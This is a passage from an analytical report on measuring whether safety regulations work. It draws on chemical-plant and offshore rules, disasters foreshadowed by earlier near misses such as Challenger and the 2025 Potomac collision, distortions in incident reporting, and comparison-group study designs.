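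The EPA had thought OSHA's forecast too optimistic. It assumed that the 1992 rule would prevent 50% of accidents and its own rule another 25%. Kleindorfer and colleagues consider the second figure close to the reported fall of 22%. However, the EPA's 25% was a share of the original number of accidents, equal to half of those it expected to remain after the 1992 rule. If the 1992 rule had already had its full effect by the first filing, the EPA's forecast implied a fall of about 50%. The agency later adopted a goal of only a 5% reduction between 2003 and 2011.

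The study had no comparison group of unregulated plants, and its "before" period was already affected by regulation. The first histories start in 1994, two years after the OSHA rule, and end in 1999, three years after companies learned of the EPA rule.

The study may also have missed some of the rule's benefits. The number of facilities filing fell from 15,145 to 12,065, partly because owners reduced their stocks of dangerous chemicals below the reporting threshold or switched to safer ones, as some waterworks did when they stopped using chlorine gas. These facilities could be among the rule's greatest successes, but they dropped out of the comparison because they no longer had to file.

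### British offshore safety cases

In July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required every offshore operator to write a *safety case*, a documented argument that the operator has identified and controlled the major hazards on an installation. An installation cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case.

The public inquiry into Piper Alpha also led to a national database of oil and gas leaks. The database opened in October 1992, months before the safety case regulations took effect in 1993, so it has almost no data from before the regulations. Operators had also begun to improve their platforms soon after the disaster, well before the law required it. No credible evaluation has separated the effect of safety cases from these other changes.

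The number of leaks can vary considerably under the same rules. Releases that the regulator classed as major or significant rose from 61 in 2008–09 to 85 in 2009–10, a difference of about two standard deviations. The absence of another Piper Alpha is also weak evidence that safety cases work. Britain had been producing oil or gas offshore for about 20 years when the disaster happened. If safety cases had achieved nothing and disasters on that scale happened once every 20 years on average, there would still be about a one in five chance of having none in the 33 years since 1993.

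### Do small failures predict large releases?

The four tiers are useful as early warnings only if failures in the lower tiers share causes with the releases at the top, which is the assumption behind Heinrich's triangle. There is little published evidence on whether they do. At Texas City, releases increased and staff fell behind on safety tasks before the explosion, as the theory would predict. But investigators examined those figures because the refinery had exploded. To judge how useful the figures were as a warning, we would need to know how many other refineries had similar trends and no disaster.

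The American accident histories support the theory less. Accidents without consequences fell by about a fifth, but accidents that affected people or property off site fell by only 6%. Chance or a change in reporting could explain the difference, so this is not strong evidence against a connection.

Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet reported in 2011 that Norwegian installations where workers gave worse answers to questions about safety tended to have more hydrocarbon leaks. This is some evidence that leading indicators can predict releases, but it doesn't show that they predict disasters.

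A single refinery with two large releases (Tier 1 events) a year would need more than 23 years of data before a change, and as many after it, to detect that the rate had halved. Researchers could combine data from many sites, but API recommends publishing only Tiers 1 and 2. It intends Tiers 3 and 4, which include measures such as overdue inspections, for internal use, so outsiders can't check whether a refinery with many overdue inspections goes on to have more large releases.

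### Voluntary indicators and their critics

Industry argues for a voluntary standard on the grounds that engineers at a plant know best which failures matter there, and that common definitions for the upper tiers allow fair comparisons between companies. A voluntary standard can also spread beyond any one regulator's jurisdiction. SPE's *Revised Report From IOGP Focuses on Process-Safety KPIs* describes how an international association of oil and gas producers revised its guidance to incorporate changes from practice 754.

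Critics object that the companies being measured had too much influence over the measures. The steelworkers' union withdrew from the drafting committee in 2009. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the committee also had none of the regulators, community leaders or environmental groups that the CSB had asked for, although API had invited a wide range of participants. The CSB still accepted the standard as an adequate alternative, because the committee had followed national rules on openness and balance and the third edition included several improvements.

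The industry is probably right that some Tier 4 measures would mean little to outsiders. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from testing whether the lower tiers work as warnings, and companies have not published enough evidence to show whether they do. Norway has found a reasonable compromise. Companies do the testing and report the results, and Havtil publishes failure rates for individual installations, identified only by letter codes.

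## Disasters traced back to earlier near misses

After a disaster, investigators often find that a very similar event had happened before without serious harm. Such cases persuade people that precursors matter, but we hear about these earlier events only because a disaster followed.

### A stuck valve in Ohio

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost its feedwater. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the system had too much water, and they turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About 20 minutes later they realised that the valve was open and closed another valve behind it. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, and the core survived.

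Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. This reactor had been running at 97% power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and much of the core melted.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, found that Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, had written in February 1978 that fuel damage would have been possible, perhaps probable, if Davis-Besse had been at full power. Dunn proposed clearer instructions on when operators could turn off the pumps, but the company had not sent them to its customers by the time of the accident.

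The commission also found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at the company's plants. A count of stuck valves would therefore have been a poor guide. Davis-Besse was informative because Dunn could work out from that single event that a stuck valve could lead trained operators to turn off the pumps they needed.

### Seals and foam on the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 because hot gas leaked past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. NASA had found heat damage to the same kind of seal after seven earlier flights. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued that cold weather made the seals more dangerous. But the discussion focused on the flights with damage, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so the effect of temperature was unclear.

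The commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident included earlier flights without seal damage when it compared damage with temperature. All four launches with a seal temperature of 63°F (17°C) or lower had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The commission chose the 63°F dividing line in hindsight, but *Challenger* launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle. The engineers already had data that could have warned them, but they needed to include the flights without damage to see the pattern clearly.

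NASA officials had also found the damage reassuring. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one-third of its radius, and they described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

*Columbia* was lost in February 2003 after a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The investigation board found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Counting flights with foam loss would have taught officials little, since most flights had it and landed safely. Foam loss from the same part of the tank was a more specific warning, and the board knew of six earlier flights where it had happened. On the latest of these, in October 2002, the foam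 dented a booster, but managers let the next shuttle fly before anyone had fixed the problem.

### Helicopters near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided at about 278 feet near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was on Route 4, which followed the Potomac River and had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. In an urgent report, *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an aircraft on the normal descent to runway 33.

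The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives three counts of how often airliners and helicopters had come close to each other. The counts cover 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024.

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 1 in 62 operations |
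| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 1 in 11,100 |

The report gives the 85 very close events as 0.004% of operations, but its own counts work out to 0.009%. It also mentions 85 voluntary pilot reports of close calls, which are a different set of events that happens to have the same count.

The FAA's air traffic organisation had the radar records, as did a programme through which the agency and airlines share safety information, but neither routinely counted the close approaches. The airline that operated the jet could not see these records. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chairwoman, testified in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the Army did not take part in the programme or ask the FAA for data. The Army also had no system for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew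 above the route's maximum altitude.

An automated FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy explains that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. However, a helicopter and an airliner could pass within 75 feet of each other vertically without either crew breaking the altitude limit.

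After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. The FAA did not adopt the proposal. It also refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, saying that "hotspots" were for ground movements.

In January 2026 the Board listed the position of the route among the probable causes, along with the FAA's failure to review its routes and data or act on earlier recommendations. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* also lists too much reliance on visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of possible altimeter errors.

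The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the collision and removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. The FAA's *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026) made the restrictions permanent from 23 January 2026. Only essential helicopter flights, such as those for medical emergencies and active police work, may now enter the area, and controllers restrict the use of certain runways while those flights are there. The Department of Transportation also lists ending visual separation within five nautical miles of the airport among the changes.

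Negotiators in Congress agreed on the final text of a wider law, the ROTOR Act, on 7 December 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The bill would require aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, and would narrow the exemption that let military helicopters fly without broadcasting theirs. In the Board's simulation of the collision, such equipment first alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, about 40 seconds earlier than the onboard collision-avoidance system. Congress had not yet voted on the text when Scripps News published *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

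### How often the same signal came to nothing

In each of these cases, people could have acted on a warning before the disaster, but it is much harder to say how strongly that warning predicted a disaster.

| Disaster | Earlier signal | Known occurrences without disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Relief valve stuck open at a plant from the same manufacturer | 9 |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | Heat damage to booster seals | 7 flights |
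| *Columbia*, 2003 | Foam lost from the same part of the tank | 6 flights |
| Washington, 2025 | Airliner and helicopter within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 in 39 months |

As at Texas City, investigators looked for these signals because a disaster had followed. Equally alarming signals may have occurred elsewhere without a disaster, so it would be wrong to conclude that a stuck valve has a one in ten chance of destroying a reactor.

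The Washington figures show how little an official can predict from a raw count alone. At the end of 2024, an official could have seen that 15,214 close approaches had produced no collision. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision per close approach was then below about 1 in 5,000. Using only the 85 very close events, the limit was about 1 in 28 per event. Multiplying each limit by its number of events gives the same result, up to three collisions in 39 months, or nearly one a year. The number of events cancels out, so the official would get the same answer from knowing only that 39 months had passed without a collision.

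To do better, the official would need an independent estimate of how likely a close approach is to become a collision. The radar counts do not record whether the pilots could see each other, so a helicopter crew watching an airliner pass in daylight counts the same as two crews unaware of each other at night.

Comparing airports could also have misled the official. Between February 2020 and February 2025, pilots near Reagan airport received collision-avoidance instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights. The national average was 21.7, and Reagan ranked 114th of 257 airports. The system does not give these instructions to aircraft descending below 900 feet, so this measure left out the altitude at which the collision happened.

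The trend may have been a warning. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* counted 99 occasions in 2024 when helicopters on the same routes came within 500 feet of airliners. The Board's average since 2018 was 5.6 a month, or about 67 a year, though that average is uncertain because it implies 62 months of data and the dates given span 86. If both counts used the same method, 2024 was nearly four standard deviations above average under the Poisson model. A rise that large would have justified an investigation, but not a prediction that a collision was imminent.

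The stronger, more specific evidence was the 75-foot gap on the charts, the cluster of encounters that a map would have shown at the accident site, and the controllers' explanations of what could go wrong there. The map would also have shown clusters north and south of the airport, so the FAA could not have predicted from even this evidence where a collision would happen. But it was enough to justify moving the route, because the FAA could see that 75 feet was too little without knowing the exact odds of a collision.

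The Board has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. This would let researchers count encounters at airports that have had no collisions.

### How people interpret a near miss

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied why people so often fail to act on near misses. In a 2008 paper, they asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge the manager of an uncrewed space mission. Everyone read about the same questionable decisions, but in different versions the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much like the successful one and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

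In another experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a dust storm was forecast. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely than the others to drive on, and they felt the risk was lower.

Becoming more confident after a lucky escape is sometimes reasonable. Suppose every storm on a route has the same chance of wrecking a rover, and you think that chance is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Your estimate of the danger should start at 30% and fall to about 16% after three safe trips, because safe trips are more likely if the chance is 10%. But if you already know that the chance is 30%, three safe trips should not change your estimate.

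Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested this more directly in a 2011 paper about hurricanes. People who learned that a house had escaped earlier storms by chance were less willing to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, the researchers told participants the probability that the next hurricane would cause damage, and varied it. Learning of past escapes still made people less likely to evacuate, which is hard to explain as sensible learning.

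The same three researchers showed in 2012 that wording can reverse the effect. Participants took more risks when a description presented a near miss as a disaster that *did not happen*, but more precautions when it drew attention to harm that *almost happened*. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

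These choices were hypothetical, and an engineer with months to study a fault may do better. However, a study of real airlines matches the experiments. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that their safety improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear sign of danger. The study was observational, so other differences between the events could have contributed to the result.

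### Deciding in advance how to read the record

People evaluating a safety rule can make the same mistake. Suppose the FAA's restrictions had left the number of close approaches unchanged, and another three years passed without a collision. If a critic said the rule had failed to reduce the danger, a supporter could reply that thousands of safe encounters proved that pilots and controllers were coping well. As with the station blackout rule, the remedy is to make a forecast beforehand and specify which events to count and what result would show that the rule had failed. The 85 very close events amount to about 26 a year. If the FAA had predicted at most five a year under the new restrictions, one year of data would have been a severe test, since the chance of five or fewer at the old rate is below one in a million. The FAA would also have to count encounters in the surrounding airspace, in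 case helicopters had moved the danger there.

In its January 2026 rule, however, the FAA says that the restrictions should significantly reduce the risk and that it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, but it doesn't estimate how much the number of close approaches should fall. The ROTOR Act would require congressional auditors to compare how often agencies used the broadcasting exemption before and after the reform. The comparison would show whether military and other government aircraft had become easier to track, but not whether they were staying farther from airliners.

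## How changes in reporting distort near-miss trends

Radar records close encounters between aircraft whether or not anyone chooses to mention them. Most other precursor counts depend on people who notice an event and decide to report it, so each count is the product of two quantities:

**reported events = true events × reporting probability**

The reporting probability is the chance that an event is recorded if it happens. In the invented example below, an industry starts with 1,000 near misses a year, and staff report 40% of them. Rule C prevents 30% of near misses and protects the people who report them. Rule D fines companies for every near miss they report, so staff stop discussing their mistakes and near misses become more common.

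| | True events | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| With Rule C | 700 | 70% | 490 |
| With Rule D | 1,200 | 20% | 240 |

Rule C works but appears to have failed because reports rise by 22.5%. Under Rule D, reports fall by 40% even though the industry becomes more dangerous. Data from a larger industry with more events would reduce the effect of chance but would not remove this distortion. Under Rule C, the ratio of reports after the rule to reports before it would still be too high by a factor of 70/40, or 1.75.

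An analyst who knows only whether a rule made people more or less willing to report can sometimes tell whether true events rose or fell. If the rule encouraged reporting and reports still fell, true events must have fallen by at least as much. If it discouraged reporting and reports still rose, true events must have risen. But if reports rose after a rule that encouraged reporting, or fell after one that discouraged it, the analyst can't tell which way true events moved.

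Reporting probabilities can be very low. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a comparison of hospital incident reports with patients' medical records. Doctors had reviewed the records of a sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 and identified cases in which care had harmed the patient. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of these cases, often because staff had not thought of them as reportable. When the reporting probability is this low, a small change in it has a large effect on the number of reports. A rise from 14% to 20% would increase reports by 43% even if patients were no more likely to be harmed.

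### American air traffic controllers

Near American airports, controllers usually have to keep aircraft at least three nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Until 2012 the FAA counted a controller's failure to keep aircraft far enough apart as an "operational error".

In July 2008 the FAA began introducing the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which let controllers report their own mistakes without punishment unless they had been grossly negligent or broken the law. Controllers had filed more than 41,000 reports by the end of 2011, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012). *Aviation Safety* (2011), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes two other changes. In July 2009 the FAA stopped attaching controllers' names to errors in its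 official database. A year later it stopped setting a maximum number of errors for each facility, because officials thought these limits had tempted supervisors not to report less serious errors.

| Fiscal year | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported operational errors | 1,338 | 1,391 | 1,349 | 1,234 | 1,887 | 1,895 |

The FAA attributed the 53% national jump in air traffic errors in 2010 mostly to better reporting. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) tested that explanation at the centres that guide high-altitude flights. Computers there had detected errors for years, so a new willingness to report should have made little difference. Errors at these centres still rose by 39%, from 353 to 489, and the auditors concluded that part of the national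 increase was real.

The figures support an even stronger conclusion, that better reporting explains very little of the jump if true errors grew equally fast inside and outside the high-altitude centres. Outside the centres, errors rose from 881 to 1,398. But 147 of the additional errors were landings in Southern California that the FAA reclassified after withdrawing a waiver that had let aircraft land closer together. Without them, the rise outside the centres was 42%, almost the same as the rise inside.

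A comparison over three years suggests the opposite. Between early 2008 and early 2011, the rate of reported errors rose by 97% near airports but only 13% at high altitude, according to GAO. If true errors again grew equally fast, the probability that an error near an airport was reported must have risen by a factor of about 1.7. This comparison uses single quarters, and the high-altitude centres recorded only about 100 errors a quarter, so the 13% is imprecise. The automatic record also depended partly on people. FAA officials thought recorded errors at the centres might have risen partly because staff had become less likely to ask for errors to be reclassified. Both explanations probably account for some of the increase, but these data can't show how much each contributed.

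ATSAP, a reform meant to improve reporting, could have either lowered or raised the official count. Its reports did not go into the official database, and a controller who filed one usually had no further duty to tell a supervisor, which would lower the count. But FAA officials told GAO that controllers who felt less accountable might take more risks, which could increase the actual number of errors.

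In fiscal 2012 the FAA switched on automatic detection near airports, and its *Air Traffic Organization 2012 Safety Report* reported 4,394 cases in which aircraft came too close to each other. That was more than twice the 2011 figure, but the new total also included cases that pilots had caused.

HeraldNet's *Close calls in U.S. skies increase, FAA says* (2013) reported an FAA vice-president's argument that risk had declined because the most dangerous cases made up a smaller share of the total. This argument is weak because a measure that divides serious events by all events improves whenever people get better at finding minor ones. The FAA classed 41 cases as high-risk, or 9.3 per 1,000, below its limit of 20. If it had found the same 41 but only 1,895 cases in all, the 2011 total, the rate would have been 21.6 per 1,000, above the limit.

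### Denmark's immunity law

In 1997 Denmark's aviation regulator had to release the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). Parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory but protected the people who reported. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours is immune from punishment, unless it involves an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. The law also allows fines for failing to report and for revealing a reporter's identity.

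According to Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of a new system, up from 15 the year before. Most of this 65-fold increase, which advocates of immunity often quote, probably comes from a change in what controllers had to report, since the new system also covered small deviations and technical faults. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, a fairer comparison, rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports of operational events rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

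Danish airspace is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year. If the true number of these events stayed the same, controllers had previously reported at most about a third of them, even if they reported every one afterwards.

Trends could mislead even after the law was well established. In autumn 2002 the regulator ran a campaign about runway incursions. Reported incursions by private Danish aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. Christensen describes this as gradual improvement. The campaign probably made pilots more likely to report incursions at first, and it may also have made them more careful. But some of the later fall may have occurred because pilots forgot the campaign and reported less.

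### Why people report or keep quiet

Dekker and Laursen write that every system that switched to confidential reporting has seen a huge increase in reports. Organisations whose reforms failed are less likely to publish their figures, but a case in which reporting became riskier supports the claim. FlightGlobal reported that Dutch controllers' incident reports halved after three controllers were prosecuted in 2000 over a runway incursion at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport.

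Fines can discourage reporting if they punish the incident itself, or encourage it if they punish failure to report and people think someone might find out. American reactor operators have this expectation because NRC inspectors work on site.

Managers may also gain from a low count. The FAA used to base air traffic managers' pay rises partly on how few errors their facilities reported. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that investigations in 2005 and 2008 found managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth radar facility had deliberately recorded controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as non-events. The FAA's own checks had not uncovered the practice.

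Publication can also discourage reporting if it exposes individuals or companies to blame. Denmark now publishes only anonymous statistics and analysis. This protects reporting, but outsiders can't use the figures to see which companies have a problem.

Officials can also change a count by redefining what it includes. In August 2011, controllers at Charlotte airport in North Carolina cleared 157 take-offs and landings while part of a disabled airliner stuck out into the runway's protected area. The FAA first recorded each one as a runway incursion, then decided that none of them were. If it had kept them, recorded controller errors would have risen by about 9% in 2011 instead of staying level.

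A new safety law can change several of the incentives to report near misses at once, but an evaluator needs those incentives to stay the same to compare reports from before and after the law.

### Corrections and what they assume

The simplest correction is to track only events too serious to hide. At American airports with control towers, the rate of reported runway incursions rose from 11.4 per million take-offs and landings in 2004 to 17.8 in 2010. Over the same period, serious incursions fell from 28 to 6. New ground radar may explain part of the overall rise, since it alerts controllers to incursions they could have missed. GAO found that reports increased at many airports after the FAA installed it. The fall in serious incursions is therefore probably a better guide to safety than the rise in all reported incursions.

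The method assumes that people report nearly all serious events both before and after the rule, but they don't always. By June 2011 controllers had filed 253 ATSAP reports that analysts classed as potentially hazardous, and 74 of the reported events were missing from the official database. Serious events are also rare, so their trends are less precise. Serious incursions rose from seven in 2011 to 18 in 2012, and chance alone would produce a change that large about 4% of the time.

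Automatic records don't depend on people's willingness to report, but their counts can be compared over time only if the detector and its settings stay the same. People also have to check what the detector finds. The FAA expected the new detectors near airports to add 600 to 900 cases a day for review, and it had 16 investigators. They reviewed only cases in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. If the FAA had hired more staff and raised that threshold, the count would have gone up even if aircraft were flying no closer together than before.

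If two sources record the same kind of event, an analyst can estimate how many events both of them missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. For safety events, the formula is

**estimated true events = (events in source A × events in source B) / events in both**

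Suppose that a detector in the industry with Rule C picks up 30% of near misses, regardless of whether staff report them.

| | Staff reports | Detector records | In both | Estimated true events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Rule C | 400 | 300 | 120 | 1,000 |
| With Rule C | 490 | 210 | 147 | 700 |

The estimate recovers the 30% fall that the staff reports did not show. It depends on matching the records correctly and on the two sources being independent, meaning that an event in one is as likely as any other event to be in the second. Staff and detectors may both find the most obvious events. If this raised the overlap before the rule from 120 to 160, the estimate would be 750, which is far too low. Sources can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. For example, a controller who files an ATSAP report may not also tell a supervisor. If the estimate is off by the same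 proportion before and after a rule, the error cancels out of the rate ratio, but a rule that changes who reports to whom can also change the error.

In 2010 controllers described 7,876 events in ATSAP reports, and the official database contained 2,723 of them. If the two sources were independent, the official database captured about 35% of all events and about 71% of the potentially hazardous ones. FAA officials said most of the missing events were probably minor, and the higher figure for hazardous events is consistent with this.

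Auditing a random sample takes more work but needs fewer assumptions. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General checked 70 ATSAP reports of events that managers supposedly didn't know about, and found four in which the controller mentioned having discussed the event with a supervisor. The auditors estimated that 5.7% of such reports were mislabeled, plus or minus 4.6 percentage points.

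To find events that nobody reported, auditors have to sample the activity itself, such as hours of radar recordings or patients' medical records, because auditing reports can only find errors in them. Measuring a reporting probability of 40% to within five percentage points takes about 370 true events. If auditors checked that many both before and after Rule C, they could estimate its rate ratio as 0.70, with a 95% range of about 0.61 to 0.81, counting only the uncertainty from the audits. That would be enough to show that the rule had worked, even though reports rose.

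When a definition changes, officials can count events under both the old and new definitions for a few years. If the old definition gives 1,000 events in a year and the new one gives 2,500, an analyst can multiply earlier counts by 2.5 to make them roughly comparable. This assumes the mix of events was similar in earlier years. The FAA planned to run its old and new risk measures side by side for two years and then have them independently reviewed.

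If none of these corrections is possible, an analyst can still bound the effect. Suppose experts agree only that the reporting probability was between 30% and 50% before Rule C and between 60% and 80% afterwards. The 22.5% rise in reports is then consistent with anything from a 54% fall in actual near misses to a 2% rise. The analyst couldn't say for certain that the rule had worked, but could reject the claim that it had made near misses 22.5% more common. The bounds are only as reliable as the experts' limits, so the experts should set those limits before they see the new counts.

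### Rules that create their own records

Some rules require companies to report events that nobody recorded before, so there is no earlier data to compare with. About 24% of the 3,617 reports that Denmark received in 2002 were in a new air traffic category, and many of these described events that had previously gone unreported. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents can have the same problem.

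The first year of reports makes a poor baseline because people take time to learn a new system. The Danish regulator received 205 reports in December 2001, a few months after the law took effect, and 444 in September 2003. An evaluator who used December 2001 as the baseline could easily have concluded that Danish aviation was becoming much more dangerous.

Analysts can sometimes rebuild the missing years from records kept for another purpose. The Oak Ridge analysts could score reactor precursors back to 1969 because plants had already filed thousands of event reports, and the NTSB counted close approaches near Reagan airport from stored radar data. Medical records, maintenance logs and insurance claims can also work if organisations kept them consistently before and after the rule. The same analysts should classify the old and new events together, ideally without knowing the dates, so that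 a change in their standards is not mistaken for a change in safety.

If no usable older records exist, legislators can require reporting a year or two before the safety requirements take effect. Delaying them leaves people less protected in the meantime, so the delay is easier to justify when companies need that time to comply anyway.

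## Studies with comparison groups and random assignment

Even a complete record of near misses would not show how many there would have been without the rule. When a rule applies to only some firms, or to different firms at different times, researchers can estimate that number from the firms it does not cover at the time. When a rule applies to every firm at once, as the NRC's action plan did after Three Mile Island, they can still compare the industry's near misses with those from before the rule.

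| Design | What researchers compare with | Main assumption | How they check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | The industry's own earlier trend | The trend would have continued | See whether the early years predict the later years before the rule |
| Difference-in-differences | Firms outside the rule | Both groups would have changed in the same proportion | See whether they moved together before the rule |
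| Staggered start dates | Places the rule has not yet reached | Places did not adopt early because their safety was already changing | Compare earlier trends, and see whether each place changes when its own rule starts |
| Size threshold | Firms just below the threshold | Firms on either side are otherwise alike | Look for firms crowding just below it, and for other differences across it |
| Random assignment | Firms not drawn in the lottery | Only chance separates the groups | Compare the groups beforehand, and count how many drop out of each |

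### Extending an old trend

Suppose an industry's near misses have been falling by 5% a year. The total for the five years after a new rule will be 23% lower than the total for the five years before it, even if the rule does nothing. An *interrupted time series* avoids crediting the rule with that drop by extending the old trend and comparing the new record with it. But small errors in the estimated trend build up. If an analyst estimates the old decline at 3% a year when it was really 5%, after ten years a useless rule will seem to have cut near misses by 19%.

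From April 1994 the government divided British Rail into about 100 organisations and privatised them, and some people feared that this would compromise safety. Because the whole main-line railway changed hands, *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) compared the privatised railway with British Rail's own record. In the 27 years before privatisation, accidents per train-kilometre had fallen in every main class. Evans extended those trends to 2003 and found that the privatised railway had fewer accidents of every class than they predicted. Deaths in collisions and derailments, however, were higher than predicted, because so many people died at Ladbroke Grove.

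Evans found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe. According to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007), he also estimated that about 150 people had probably survived who would have died if the old trends had continued. The writer Christian Wolmar objected that privatisation had contributed to crashes such as Hatfield. Both could be right, since a reform can help to cause one derailment and still leave fewer accidents overall.

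The design can't separate the effect of privatisation from the effects of other changes after 1994, such as the fitting of the Train Protection and Warning System. Evans's cautious conclusion is better supported than the figure of 150 lives, which privatisation may have had little to do with.

### Comparing firms inside and outside a rule

*Difference-in-differences* sets the change at firms under a rule against the change at firms outside it. For counts of events, the simplest version divides one rate ratio by the other:

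**effect of the rule = rate ratio for covered firms / rate ratio for comparison firms**

If near misses fall from 200 to 120 at firms covered by the rule and from 200 to 160 at other firms, the rate ratios are 0.6 and 0.8. The first divided by the second is 0.75, so the rule seems to have prevented a quarter of the near misses that covered firms would otherwise have had.

A study with a comparison group needs more data because that group's count also varies by chance. A simple before-and-after study needs about 47 events before the rule to detect a halving of the event rate with 80% power. A study with an equally large comparison group whose rate stays constant needs about 80 events in each group before the rule. Half of the American reactor fleet has about 3.7 precursors a year, so collecting 80 would take about 22 years.

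*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) studied safety at American reactors using events more common than disasters. When electricity markets opened to competition around 2000, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared the sold reactors with the rest, before and after the sales, and adjusted for differences such as size and technology.

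The measures were fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and *initiating events*, which are unplanned shutdowns or power changes that indicate a malfunction. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The sold reactors also generated more electricity, so they had more operating time in which something could go wrong.

Hausman (2014) described the estimates as "noisy" because unsafe events are infrequent. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods. The effects became much smaller and less significant, and were not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to the criticisms. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that the sales made reactors less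 safe, but only weak evidence that the sales made them safer.

Hausman's study tests ownership and incentives, not a safety rule, because the NRC regulated both groups of reactors. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance because every shutdown cost them profits, and warns that the result might not hold under a weaker regulator. That incentive is also stronger for unplanned shutdowns, which cost the owner money immediately, than for precursors such as a faulty standby generator, which may cost nothing until someone finds the fault.

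A study of American trucking shows why researchers should measure harm as well as compliance. In December 2017, federal regulators began enforcing a rule requiring drivers to record their working hours on electronic devices, which are harder to falsify than paper logbooks. Scott, Balthrop and Miller compared small carriers with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

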